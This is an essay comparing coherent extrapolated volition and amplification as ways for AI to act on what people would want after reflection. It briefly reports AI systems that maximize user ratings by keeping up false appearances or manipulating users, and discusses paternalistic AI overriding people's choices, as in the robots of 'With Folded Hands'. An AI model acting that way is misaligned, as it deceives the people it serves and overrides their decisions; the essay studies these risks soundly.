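# Hypothetical Idealization and Actual Deliberation as Guides to What People Would Want

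## Why present wishes are not enough, and two ways to go beyond them

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and amplification are two proposals for how an AI system could act on what people would want after learning more and thinking longer, rather than on what they ask for now. CEV defines these wishes hypothetically, as what humans would want if they knew more and had better judgment. The AI works out the answers and acts where they agree. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Amplification starts with real people, who answer questions with the help of AI assistants and build hard judgments from many small ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described it as a way to train AI on tasks too large for any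 one person to judge.

Both proposals assume that a person's present wishes are a poor guide for a powerful machine, and that the machine should not simply replace those wishes with its own idea of what is good.

### Decision and volition

Yudkowsky introduces the problem with a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks a helper for that box. The helper knows the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is box A, but his *volition* is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. More generally, a person's volition is what they would choose under a stated set of improvements, the simplest of which is knowing one more fact.

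The helper could tell Fred to ask for box B, or open both boxes and let him look. The helper could also hand him box B unasked, move the diamond into box A without a word, or let him lose so that he takes more care next time. These courses leave very different amounts of the choice to Fred. What Yudkowsky does not accept as help is to hand over box A and consider the job done, and he has four ways of saying why:

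- Fred would be happier on opening box B.
- Fred will predictably look back on box A and wish he had chosen the other one.
- Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and "box A" was only his guess at which box that was.
- Fred would have chosen box B if he had known the answer to one question of fact.

All four formulations favor box B here, so it doesn't matter which of them best explains what helping is. In other cases they give different results. Suppose the helper puts a glass copy in box A and Fred never finds out. He is not disappointed and never regrets his choice, so the first two complaints no longer apply, but he still hasn't got what he wanted and would have chosen differently had he known. CEV relies mainly on the fourth formulation, which is a counterfactual, a statement about what would be so if something false were true. It also treats predictable regret as a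 warning that an AI should heed before it acts.

An AI that follows requests to the letter gives Fred box A every time. The loss is modest when only a diamond is at stake, but it grows with the power of whoever grants the request. Yudkowsky compares this to a genie who offers three wishes, and advises locking the bottle away unless the genie attends to volition as well as to decisions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, gives an everyday example. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring lemonade. If there is orange juice but it is poisonous, and the friend doesn't want to die, bringing it doesn't help, even though it is exactly what the friend asked for.

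An AI could sometimes avoid such mistakes by asking people more questions before it acts, and in Fred's case a single sentence would be enough. But Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives several reasons not to expect reliable answers in general. Quick answers tend to reflect biased judgment. Some questions need expertise that the person lacks. For example, judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice takes knowledge of both medicine and law. Other questions, such as how to design the best transit system for a city, take more thinking than anyone can do in the time available. The wording of a question matters too. In a trust game, one player gives money to another, who decides how much to return. Asking earlier players how much the second player *should* return can reveal what their community considers correct, while asking how much most players *do* return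 may not.

Training an AI on people's reactions is also risky because the AI can influence those reactions. Christiano and colleagues observe that user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure, correlates reasonably well with long-term benefit until a system starts to maximize it. The system may then keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Even sincere and well-informed wishes may be bad to make permanent. The Arbital page gives the example of ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They might have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle, and their descendants would have had to live with that instruction even if they no longer agreed with it. The useful question is what the Greeks could have asked for instead, since they could see that people sometimes change their minds but could not know which of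 their own opinions would change.

### The danger of overriding people

Suppose an AI instead ignores Fred's requests and acts on its own estimate of what is good for him. *With Folded Hands*, a well-known science fiction story that Yudkowsky cites, depicts the result. Its robots protect human life and keep people from pain and distress, but they disregard liberty and much else that people love. Such a robot could justify each intervention by pointing to the person's safety.

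Yudkowsky writes that in everyday life, a person trying to help a friend should not extrapolate the friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. He thinks humans are too unreliable at this and have too strong an evolved tendency to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky acknowledges that society recognizes exceptions, such as parents and children, but calls them dangerous.

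He measures how far an extrapolation goes by its *distance*, meaning how difficult it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Fred's actual decision is at distance zero. Box B is at a short distance, since Fred would agree as soon as somebody told him. Wishes that he would accept only after long education and argument are at medium distance, and wishes that he would find completely incomprehensible are at long distance.

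Yudkowsky shows how large the distance can get by turning Fred into a hunter-gatherer from a remote people and asking what the code of a benevolent AI should look like according to Fred's own volition. Fred has never heard of AI. He would need years of teaching, and he would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Several Freds who started learning from the same moment would probably end up writing different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognize any of them. Yet some of his present wishes apply directly. He would not want anyone to build a machine that covers the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

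Yudkowsky thinks the rule for friends does not carry over to machines. He imagines a genie who explains to Fred that his wish is dangerous. Fred indignantly orders the genie to stop talking back and obey, and the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting Fred. He concludes that genies and humans are different and require different precautions.

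The example makes a good case for an AI that sometimes refuses, but a weaker one for an AI that goes on to do what Fred would want after years of education. A genie who declines a lethal wish leaves Fred's life as it was, while one who acts on the wishes of a distant, better-educated Fred changes his life on grounds he cannot check. Yudkowsky treats the two cases differently, suggesting that distance should weaken the force of "do this" much faster than that of "don't do that". Later in the same essay, however, he withdraws this as a rule for the starting design, in case it makes later improvements too hard to adopt. Exempting machines from the objection to human meddlers also requires that the AI predict people reliably enough, which is assumed in the genie story.

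### Indirect normativity and reflective equilibrium

An obvious alternative is to write down what people value and have the AI pursue the list. Yudkowsky's objection to this can be put in a little notation. Let x be a possible state of the world, and suppose that its value to humans is a sum of many components, one for each human drive:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

The number 245 is only for illustration. Programmers who try to capture the first ten components will produce approximations, V₁ to V₁₀, and an AI that maximizes their sum will make mistakes wherever an approximation is inaccurate. The larger problem is that the AI gives no weight to the other 235 components. If liberty is among them, the result is robots like those in *With Folded Hands*. Yudkowsky grants that human psychology is not really based on utility functions, so even a complete list of components would describe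 people imperfectly.

*Indirect normativity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is the strategy of giving an AI a procedure that determines what is good instead of stating directly what is good. According to the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, the typical procedure refers to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The strategy is attractive because programmers need not know the answer in advance, just as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree on the experiment that would settle it. But any mistake in the procedure affects everything it produces, and programmers who do not know the right answer may have trouble recognizing a wrong one.

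Many of the proposals draw on an idea from moral philosophy, *reflective equilibrium*, to say what a good procedure should aim at. A person reaches reflective equilibrium when their general principles and particular judgments fit together after each has been open to correction by the other. Someone may hold that promises always bind, and also judge that it was right to miss a promised lunch to drive an injured stranger to hospital. They must then give up the judgment or the principle, or add an exception to the principle and test the revised version against other cases.

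Nelson Goodman described the method for logic in 1955 (reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*): we amend a rule if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied the method to justice. In the "wide" form the entry describes, a person also considers rival principles and the philosophical arguments for them. On the entry's account, the process has reached its best end point when the person is no longer inclined to revise anything.

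AI researchers tend to use "reflective equilibrium" more loosely. Irving and Askell imagine a person whose biases have been pointed out in a way that helps the person avoid them, and who then has all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think. They call the answer this person would give reflective equilibrium, and they suggest using it to define alignment, the task of getting AI to do what humans want. This looser definition refers to a hypothetical person, whereas Goodman and Rawls describe an activity that people can begin today with the minds they have. Irving and Askell themselves doubt that the concept is well defined for real humans, whose moral judgments come from a messy mixture of processes in which reasoning plays only a limited part.

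### The two methods

CEV is, in Yudkowsky's summary, what we would wish for if we had more knowledge, could think faster, "were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. An AI with detailed knowledge of human minds would predict what people changed in these ways would want, and act on their wishes where they agree. In an example from the Arbital page on CEV, nearly all of these hypothetical people might want not to be turned into paperclips, but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of pizza toppings alone. Yudkowsky means CEV as a starting procedure, to be used first to find out what procedure people would want in its place, which may be quite different from CEV. According to the Arbital page, CEV is not a plan for a first attempt at advanced AI and is only for builders who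 are already extremely confident that they can direct an AI at a complicated target.

Amplification combines small judgments from present people. A human splits a question that is too hard to answer alone into parts, gives the parts to copies of an AI assistant, and uses their responses to decide on an answer. A model then learns to reproduce the answers of the human with assistants, and becomes the assistant for the next round. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the question is which of two transit systems is better, and the parts concern usefulness, cost and possible risks. Putting the parts together takes value judgments, for instance about which risks are acceptable, and the AI is supposed to learn these along with the facts. The human expresses the goal through how he or she divides questions and weighs the answers, without stating it separately. The 2018 experiments did not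 test this part of the idea, because a hand-coded algorithm took the human's place and the five tasks were puzzles such as finding the shortest path through a graph.

Christiano and colleagues draw the contrast with idealization themselves, though they are discussing inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers a person's goals from behavior, rather than CEV. To use that technique on tasks beyond human ability, an AI would have to predict what people would prefer without their cognitive limits. This requires a very complex model of human thinking, which no observation can confirm because nobody ever sees the preferences of a human without limits. Amplification avoids the prediction by asking an actual human at each step, but its theoretical ideal, HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), still involves hypothetical people. In HCH, a person consults a machine that imitates the same person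 consulting the same machine, and so on without end, which no real group of people could carry out.

The two approaches also share some history. Yudkowsky's essay dates from May 2004. In April 2012, Christiano precisely specified a goal for an AI in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He did not think it was an adequate solution to controlling AI, but he believed it was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to disaster. He described HCH in January 2016, and the amplification paper followed in October 2018. In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. An appendix returns to indirect normativity with more ordinary hypothetical people. Today's person chooses a delegate, by default their own near-future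 self, who chooses the next delegate, and so on until a much wiser delegate can judge the long-term consequences of an action.

Four questions bring out where the methods differ:

1. Are the hypothetical people well enough defined for there to be a fact about what they would want?
2. Does the result depend on the path, so that the same person would end up with different wishes after meeting the same arguments in another order?
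3. Can the method start from the standards that people already have for changing their minds, or do its designers have to supply those standards?
4. Can it correct the errors of present people, including errors that they would defend if someone asked?

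## What each idealizing clause changes in a person

Each idealizing clause in CEV, such as "knew more" or "thought faster", describes one change to a real person, with everything else about them kept the same. The output is what the changed person would choose. Yudkowsky describes it in roughly these terms when a reader asks how anyone could extrapolate what people would think. He says the ideal answer is whatever would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into a person's mind, had the person sit down and think for a year, or waited to see what opinions they held after growing up for fifty years. The AI estimates the results of these changes from a model of each mind, without changing the real people.

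Idealizing a person has to leave enough of them in place for the result to count as theirs. Yudkowsky points out that a programmer could call a process "volition-extrapolating" even if it replaced Fred with a potted plant and decoded the waving of its leaves. Fred would rightly object, because nothing he cares about affects how the leaves move.

### More knowledge and more thought

The "knew more" clause replaces a person's beliefs. In the two-box case, the AI corrects one belief in its model of Fred but doesn't change his desire for the diamond or how he turns a desire into a choice. This extrapolation is easy to test, because telling the real Fred where the diamond is makes him the same as the hypothetical Fred.

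The case is harder if Fred is more stubborn and refuses even to consider that the diamond might be in box B. He also refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong about this sort of thing, yet he would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. The AI can still model a Fred with the correct belief, and that Fred still asks for box B. But some of the real Fred's attitudes count against acting on this result, and others count against ignoring it. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition on this problem muddled.

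"Thought faster" gives a person more time to think but no new information. For example, someone might plan to get a tasty banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would predictably see, and prefer, a simple and elegant method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. They would have a better plan for the same goal of getting the banana.

Yudkowsky then stretches the phrase, by his own account arbitrarily, to cover thinking smarter as well. He has in mind "straightforward transforms of existing cognitive processes" that use more computing power or more neurons. This is a bigger change than having more time to think. Someone who spent an extra week thinking about the banana would recognize the new plan as their own, but extra neurons have to connect to something, and the clause doesn't specify how to connect them so that the person keeps the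 same temperament. As a precaution, he keeps track of how far the person has moved, and he counts the distance as greater the less the present person understands the result.

He also expects both operations to bring people closer to agreement. Some disagreements exist because people have guessed differently about a simple fact, and these should disappear once everyone knows it. Others exist because people have settled on poor solutions to a problem, and more thought would improve those solutions. The disagreements that remain would come from what people are like.

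### Editing a person by their own wishes

The clause "were more the people we wished we were" changes a person's traits. It starts from the observation that everyone has parts of themselves they would change if they could. Yudkowsky gives two versions of a case in which Fred might kill Steve. In the first, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Killing Steve on Fred's behalf would not help Fred, even leaving aside every other objection.

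In the second version Fred has decided to kill Steve, and explains that Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. Taking Fred at his word would now mean helping with a murder, so the AI looks inside his mind:

1. It finds that Fred holds, as an explicit moral belief, that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill.
2. It finds that Fred hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Projecting his growth forward, it predicts that this desire will become stronger over the years, even after Fred realizes that such beings are a myth of his people.
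3. It traces the history of his decision and discovers that Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him. The talk of protecting others is a rationalization.
4. It models a Fred whose hatred has diminished. This Fred repudiates the plan and is horrified at his earlier self.

Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve and classes this as a medium-distance result. He suspects we would call the distance short if people routinely modified themselves. Fred's regret after losing his hatred would then seem as ordinary as his regret about opening the wrong box.

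The third step only uncovers a fact about Fred, which "knew more" could have supplied. After learning that hatred drives him, Fred may still hate Steve and want him dead. The fourth step removes the desire, but it requires choosing what to reduce. The AI could just as easily model a Fred with weaker scruples, who would kill Steve without regret. The two edits are similar as changes to a mind, but Fred's own views favor reducing the hatred, because he believes it is a bad reason to kill and wants to be free of it.

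Beliefs and hopes of this kind belong to a person's *meta-values*, their standards for how their own values should be formed, tested and changed. A simple notation, which is not Yudkowsky's, shows where they enter. Let B be a person's beliefs, T the time and computing power they have for thinking, and D their desires and traits:

- Knew more: (B, T, D) → (B′, T, D)
- Thought faster: (B, T, D) → (B, T′, D)
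- Were more the people we wished we were: (B, T, D) → (B, T, M(D))

M stands for the changes that this person's own meta-values call for. The first two clauses name capacities that can be given to everyone, so a designer can decide how much knowledge or thinking time to add without knowing anything about Fred. But someone has to examine Fred to specify M. If Fred's neighbor regards pity as a weakness and wishes to be harder, the same clause will give the neighbor less pity. The notation separates changes that interact in a real mind. Fred's hope of becoming a celestial being rests partly on a false belief, so correcting the belief might have weakened the hope. In the example it doesn't, but only because Yudkowsky stipulates that the wish not to hate survives.

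A designer could try to avoid this dependence by specifying the improvement directly, for instance by extrapolating people's compassion but not their hatred. Yudkowsky replies that favoring compassion still depends on somebody's judgment, and that he would rather extrapolate the ability to make such judgments than build in his own. He makes a similar point about wisdom. You cannot find out what the invented word "flongy" means by asking how you would define it if you were flongier, because you would need the definition first, but you can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster. The person who is wiser by that definition can then choose the next one, moving further from the original person each round. So the third clause can use the first two, but it still has to start from the person's present judgment.

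It therefore has little to offer where people lack the relevant wishes. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20% of people are nice, care about being nice, or would become nice when extrapolated. The other 80% might approve a rule that lets anyone with computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them, because the rule would not harm the 80%. He thinks it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, but he calls his evidence for this worthless and accepts that CEV as he defines it could have such an outcome. More knowledge and faster thought might not help, since these people may not be mistaken about the facts.

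"Had grown up farther together" means that a person develops among other people. Real people predictably interact, and some of the forces between them make them nicer, so Yudkowsky does not want the AI to extrapolate who Fred would become if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell. The AI therefore extrapolates a whole population together, and what Fred ends up wanting depends partly on the others. The extrapolated people may judge some influences not worth including, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. Yudkowsky grants that social interaction is probably intractable for real-world prediction, but he thinks the same is true of a single person's volition, so he asks the AI only for what is predictable and for an estimate of the uncertainty.

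### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three measures to describe how an extrapolation can become unreliable or hard to act on. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them with something more elegant.

*Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. If you will predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one, there is no spread. If an AI can predict only a 30% chance that you will want one, there is spread, whether the uncertainty comes from quantum randomness, facts that are settled but unknown, or a calculation too large to carry out.

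*Muddle* is how much the wish contradicts itself. Suppose you wouldn't want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but would complain indignantly that you had wanted one if you didn't. An AI might predict both reactions perfectly and still have no way to satisfy you, so a wish can be badly muddled without any spread.

*Distance* covers both how hard it is to explain the wish to the present person and how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. An AI might be confident about a wish at long distance that the person would still find incomprehensible.

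The wish to be a better person can increase or reduce spread. If Fred is unsure what kind of person he wants to be, that uncertainty carries over into hundreds or millions of later decisions. But the wish can also settle a question, since someone who can't decide between living in Detroit and in Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. The effect on distance is easier to foresee. Yudkowsky warns that extrapolating this wish may add a lot of distance, and may eventually lead to a being too powerful and alien for the present person to comprehend.

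He would give such beings a strong power to object but much less power to direct. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves attach a huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. He says this may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes. Part of his reasoning is that an AI needs less influence over the world to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one, so he asks for less agreement before a veto than before a positive instruction.

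This caution makes sense when a mistaken instruction would do more damage than a mistaken veto, but a veto can also do harm. Protecting the cheesecakes means restraining a person who wants to throw one away, for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky also lists practices that later generations might consider crimes, including keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. A veto on schooling would transform childhood. His rule partly allows for this by requiring more agreement for vetoes that exclude a wider range of futures, but he does not explain how to measure that range.

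He calls the combination of spread and muddle "chaos." When there is too much of it, he wants a young AI not to guess but to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or to suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

### The later wording

Arbital's restatement of CEV keeps the general idea but changes the conditions. The new wording is probably Yudkowsky's own, since LessWrong's copy of the page, last updated in August 2023, lists him first among the editors of the Arbital text.

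| Yudkowsky in 2004 | Arbital |
|---|---|
| Knew more | Knew everything the AI knew |
| Thought faster | Could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Knew ourselves perfectly and had better self-control or ability to modify ourselves |
| Had grown up farther together | No counterpart in the list |

In the 2004 examples, Fred learns where a diamond is and somebody thinks about a banana for an extra week. Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky mentions a year of thinking and fifty years of growing up, which a person could still live through. He also considers far more distant selves, such as ones who value cheesecake, but as possible results of taking an extrapolation far enough. The Arbital conditions require a change on that scale. No one can live through learning everything a superintelligence knows, or weigh every argument at its speed.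 A person changed that much would still reach some familiar conclusions, such as not wanting to be turned into paperclips. For many other conclusions, today's person could not tell whether they were wise or the extrapolation had gone wrong, and by the 2004 standards these would be at long distance from the start.

The new wording does settle how far to extrapolate, which "more" and "faster" leave open. In 2004 Yudkowsky treated the amount as something the procedure might adjust. One rule he was prepared to accept would have the AI extrapolate far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree without running into long-distance vetoes. Under the Arbital wording, the AI's own abilities set the amount. Oddly, if engineers double the AI's knowledge, they also change the hypothetical person whose wishes it is supposed to serve, although the real person hasn't changed.

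The change to the third condition is different. Self-knowledge and self-control are capacities, so the clause as worded now resembles the first two. Arbital illustrates self-knowledge with someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of the goodness of their heart. If they could see a printout of their own emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and they would change their mind. Information is enough to change this person's mind, whereas Fred had to lose some of his hatred. Self-control might do that for him, but it also raises the question, acknowledged on the page, of which parts of the self should control which others. If Fred's hatred gains better control over his conscience, Steve is in more danger than before. To know which part should be in control, the AI has to go back to Fred's meta-values, which the new wording no longer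 mentions.

The second condition, considering "all the arguments", also involves meta-values. In one of the page's harmless examples, a person wants revenge on the Capulet family, but a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations would persuade them to give it up. However, a list of everything that can change a mind would also include things that work by damaging its judgment. The companion page, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, imagines patterns of rotating spirals that effectively hack a human brain. It proposes using conditions we would endorse on reflection to separate valid arguments from things that merely change opinions. It makes a similar point with the example of a pill that makes someone want to kill people. The extrapolation starts from the mind a person actually has, so taking the pill would not make killing right; it would only make the person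 want to do something other than what is right.

None of this was a problem in the banana case, where the goal was fixed and the person could see for themselves that the new plan was simpler. The contrast between adding capacities and consulting wishes is therefore clearest for small changes. Arbital concedes that even "know more" seems complicated and value-laden, and suggests that builders might first need an AI that understands instructions as people intend them, and could then tell it to carry out CEV.

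### What can be checked today

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose training AI to a fixed minimum standard, or "floor", instead of aligning it to aggregated human preferences. Competence is the objective, while factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how the AI may pursue it. They argue that CEV's phrase "if we knew more, thought faster" already presupposes accuracy and competence. In their view, these two parts of the floor make explicit what CEV already relies on, and people can check them against the world today, unlike CEV's output.

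They suggest measuring accuracy with calibration benchmarks, which compare an AI's stated confidence with how often it is right, and with scores for its forecasts. They would judge competence by results chosen in advance, such as whether a business plan produces a viable business or a clinical recommendation improves the patient's health. They do not trust user ratings for this, because people tend to reward agreement over correction, and non-experts take fluency and length as signs of quality.

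These are good tests of what the AI knows, and it has to know where the diamond is before it can say what an informed Fred would choose. They are weaker tests of whether it can predict that choice, since an excellent forecasting record shows only that the AI knows many facts. For a single fact, someone can tell Fred and see what he asks for. Kazeev and Phan also discuss asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They consider this only a partial improvement over ordinary feedback, since a person's existing beliefs can distort the answer. The Fred who won't discuss being wrong about box A wouldn't answer at all. Neither method comes close to showing what a person would want if they knew everything the AI knows.

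The test of competence also needs a goal to measure results against. For example, a recommendation about schooling might raise a child's later earnings but reduce their autonomy. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine the measure, and treat the choice among contested goals as a legitimate disagreement about values. That is reasonable for an assistant, but it takes the user's goal as given, while the third clause of CEV allows that goal to change.

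Their own criterion excludes most of that clause. They distinguish targets that have an external benchmark from values such as attitudes to gender roles or tolerance of corruption, which have none and can only be aggregated. An AI can be right or wrong about whether Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, because that is a fact about Fred. But no benchmark shows whether he should lose the hatred or the scruple, and the only evidence is what Fred himself wishes to be like.

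Kazeev and Phan title their closing recommendations "Build the AI We Wish We Were", which resembles the clause but applies the wish to the machine. They believe that people do aspire to competence, honesty and lawfulness, but they would not let extrapolated wishes decide how an AI should behave. If idealized humanity endorsed some benevolent deception, an AI following CEV would deceive people, while theirs would still refuse. Their honesty rule therefore limits what extrapolated wishes may authorize, even when the AI has extrapolated those wishes correctly.

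A researcher could still try to test the third clause on a small scale. An AI might predict that a man who wishes he were less angry will be glad of the change after a year of therapy, and the researcher could ask him at the end of the year whether he is. If he is, the prediction was accurate. But a man who had lost his scruples over the year might be just as glad, so being glad of a change is not enough to show that it was an improvement.

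## How amplification builds answers from present human judgment

CEV relies on an AI to predict what a changed person would choose, whereas amplification leaves the person (H) as they are and changes the help they get from an assisting model (M).

### One round of the loop

In the version that Christiano and colleagues tested, H delegates parts of each question:

1. H receives a question, Q, such as which of two transit designs is better.
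2. H writes a subquestion that would help with Q, and a copy of M answers it. H reads the reply and writes another, up to a fixed number.
3. H considers the replies and writes an answer, A.
4. Engineers train M on many pairs of Q and A, so that it learns to go from question to answer in a single step.
5. The improved M becomes H's assistant, and the loop starts again.

The second and third steps are the amplification, and the fourth is the distillation. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which H answers a question with access to M. If n counts the rounds, the loop is

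M(n+1) ≈ Amp(M(n))

Here M(n) is the model after n rounds, Amp(M(n)) is H working with copies of that model, and M(n+1) is the model trained on their answers. The ≈ sign means the new model reproduces those answers only as well as its training allows. Dividing the process into rounds is a simplification, since the 2018 system updated M continuously.

M(0) answers at random, so M(1) learns to answer only the questions that H can answer without help. With M(1)'s help, H can answer questions that split into parts of that kind. M(2) learns to answer those, and so on. M always lags a little behind the combination of H and assistants that it imitates. According to Christiano and colleagues, even if ten copies of M working together do only 10% better than one copy alone, their answers are still worth training on.

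H's time is scarce, so the 2018 design adds a second model, H′, which learns to predict which subquestions H would ask and what H would conclude from the replies. H′ then produces the training answers in H's place, while H continues to supply new examples for H′ to learn from. Amplification therefore depends on predicting people, as CEV does. But H′ predicts what an actual person would do next on a small task, so anyone can check the prediction by giving H the same task.

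### A value question at three levels

In the 2018 paper, the subquestions about the two transit designs split further. The question of usefulness covers average speeds and waiting times. The question of cost covers the trade-off between paying now and paying later, which leads to a question about how much people care about the future for its own sake. The list omits the value of riders' time, although H needs some view of it to decide whether a faster line is worth a higher price.

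Suppose design A costs the city $10 million a year more than design B and saves riders a million hours a year. (These numbers and the ones below are invented.) If the designs are otherwise equal, A is better when an hour of the riders' time is worth more than $10. The table breaks down the question of whether an hour is worth that much into two more levels of questions.

| Question | Subquestions H chooses | How H weighs the replies | Where H stops |
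|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which design is better? | How many hours does A save? What does it cost? What are the risks? What is an hour of the riders' time worth? | Multiplies the hours by their value, compares the result with the extra cost, and treats the risks as equal | Asks nothing about noise or the look of the stations |
| 2. What is an hour of the riders' time worth? | What do riders pay to save an hour? Should a low-paid rider's hour count for less? | Lets the reply about fairness decide which payment figure to use | Does not ask whether waiting in the rain is worse than sitting on a bus |
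| 3. Should a low-paid rider's hour count for less? | None | Sets the smaller sums that low-paid riders pay for speed against the idea that everyone's time matters equally, and answers no | Answers directly |

Every entry in the last three columns is a judgment by a present person. Suppose riders on A's route, who are mostly low-paid, will pay $8 to save an hour, while the city average is $14. H answered no at the third level, so H uses the city average at the second. The time saved is then worth $14 million and design A wins. If H had answered yes, the time would have been worth $8 million and the city would have been better off with B. H's decision to stop also matters, because a subquestion H never asked, about waiting in the rain, might have raised the value of time on one design and not the other.

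Training starts at the lowest level and works up. In the first round, H answers the fairness question alone, and M(1) learns to give the same answer. In the second, H answers the question about the value of an hour, using M(1)'s answer on fairness. In the third, H compares the designs using M(2)'s answer of $14 for the value of an hour, and M(3) learns to compare such designs without help. The factual subquestions have their own branches.

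The H who answers the fairness question sees only that question and doesn't know which design the answer will favor. This makes it harder for H to bend a principle toward a design H already likes, but it also keeps H from noticing special features of the case, such as that most of A's riders would be tourists. The H who compares the designs sees only a dollar figure for fairness, and would have to ask about it to learn that it depends on a moral judgment.

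M(3) doesn't have to follow these steps either. Christiano and colleagues point out that the learned model may solve a task in a completely different way from the human's breakdown. They count this flexibility as an advantage because working through the parts separately can be very inefficient. The drawback is that someone who examines M(3) may find no figure for an hour of time.

### What anchors the answers

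At each step of the loop, H uses their own current judgment rather than guessing what a kinder or more intelligent H would say. H's view can change, but only because a reply contains a reason or a piece of information that H accepts. Suppose H wants to give less weight to low-paid riders' hours and asks an assistant what would follow. The assistant replies that the city would run its fast lines through rich districts. H might drop the rule because of this or might keep it, but either way the answer comes from a real person who has read the objection.

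CEV would act for a Fred whose hatred of Steve has diminished, whereas amplification relies on Fred's present judgment. An amplified Fred would get a reply explaining that his talk of protecting others is a rationalization. He might accept this, remember that he considers hatred a bad reason to kill, and drop his plan. If he dismisses it, M learns to give his answer anyway. Amplification therefore avoids the risk of editing Fred in the wrong direction, but it can't change his answer if no argument persuades him.

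H's acceptance is also an imperfect filter, because people accept bad reasons when someone presents them well. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a repost of the 2016 text that introduced HCH, Christiano writes that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests. An H who disregards every reply he can't verify himself is hard to manipulate but learns very little from his assistants.

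Hubinger expects the alignment of the ideal system to depend largely on which humans serve as H and what policy they follow. He is somewhat hopeful because designers can control what those humans do, for example by training them. But somebody has to choose the humans and write their instructions before the first question arrives, so the loop can't make those choices.

### HCH, the ideal behind the loop

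If training were perfect and the loop ran until another round changed nothing, the model M would satisfy M = Amp(M). This end point is HCH, which Christiano describes as a person, Hugh, consulting a machine that imitates Hugh consulting the same machine. According to Hubinger, training would reach HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time, so any real system is an approximation.

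Christiano calls HCH, for now, "our best way to precisely specify" a human's enlightened judgment, though he says it has plenty of problems. He is also unsure about the versions engineers could build. They might be weaker than the prediction or learning methods inside them, and they might stop reflecting the human's judgment.

Christiano's earlier text, *Implementing our considered judgment*, states the idea more mathematically. Let J be a machine that answers any question, and let R[J] be the answers a person would write after working on each question for a few days with access to J throughout. The person can also run experiments, write programs and talk to friends. If J = R[J], the extra days of work change none of J's answers, and he says the person has reached a reflective equilibrium. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided that J may answer partly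 at random.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that J is unique or good. If Hugh always repeats the machine's reply, then any reply satisfies the definition, whether it is "design A", "design B" or nonsense. A reader called cousin_it, commenting on Christiano's post, suggested a worse case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer to every question. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition if chains of questions can go on forever, and wrote that designers have to rule out bad solutions themselves.

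The usual remedy is to make sure that every chain ends. Another reader of the post asked how a chain could end, since a perfect copy of Hugh will pass the question on if Hugh does. A third reader, Vaniver, replied that Hugh should answer whatever he can and split only what is too complicated. To prove a theorem, he might ask for three smaller results that would together prove it. A copy who receives one of these may ask for still smaller results, until eventually a copy receives one he can prove directly. In the transit example, the chain ends at the question about fairness because H is willing to answer it without help.

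### Whether HCH amounts to thinking for a very long time

People who work on amplification often describe HCH as a stand-in for one person thinking for a very long time. If this is right, HCH does roughly what CEV's "thought faster" clause does, without an AI having to predict the result.

The idea drew criticism in the discussion of Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a post about getting AI systems to give people the full benefit of what the systems know. One defender gave the example of buying a house. A buyer with unlimited time could visit every neighborhood in hundreds of cities and check each for safety, price and things to do. A buyer with many clones should get much the same result by sending one to check each feature of each neighborhood, having others combine the reports, and choosing from their summaries.

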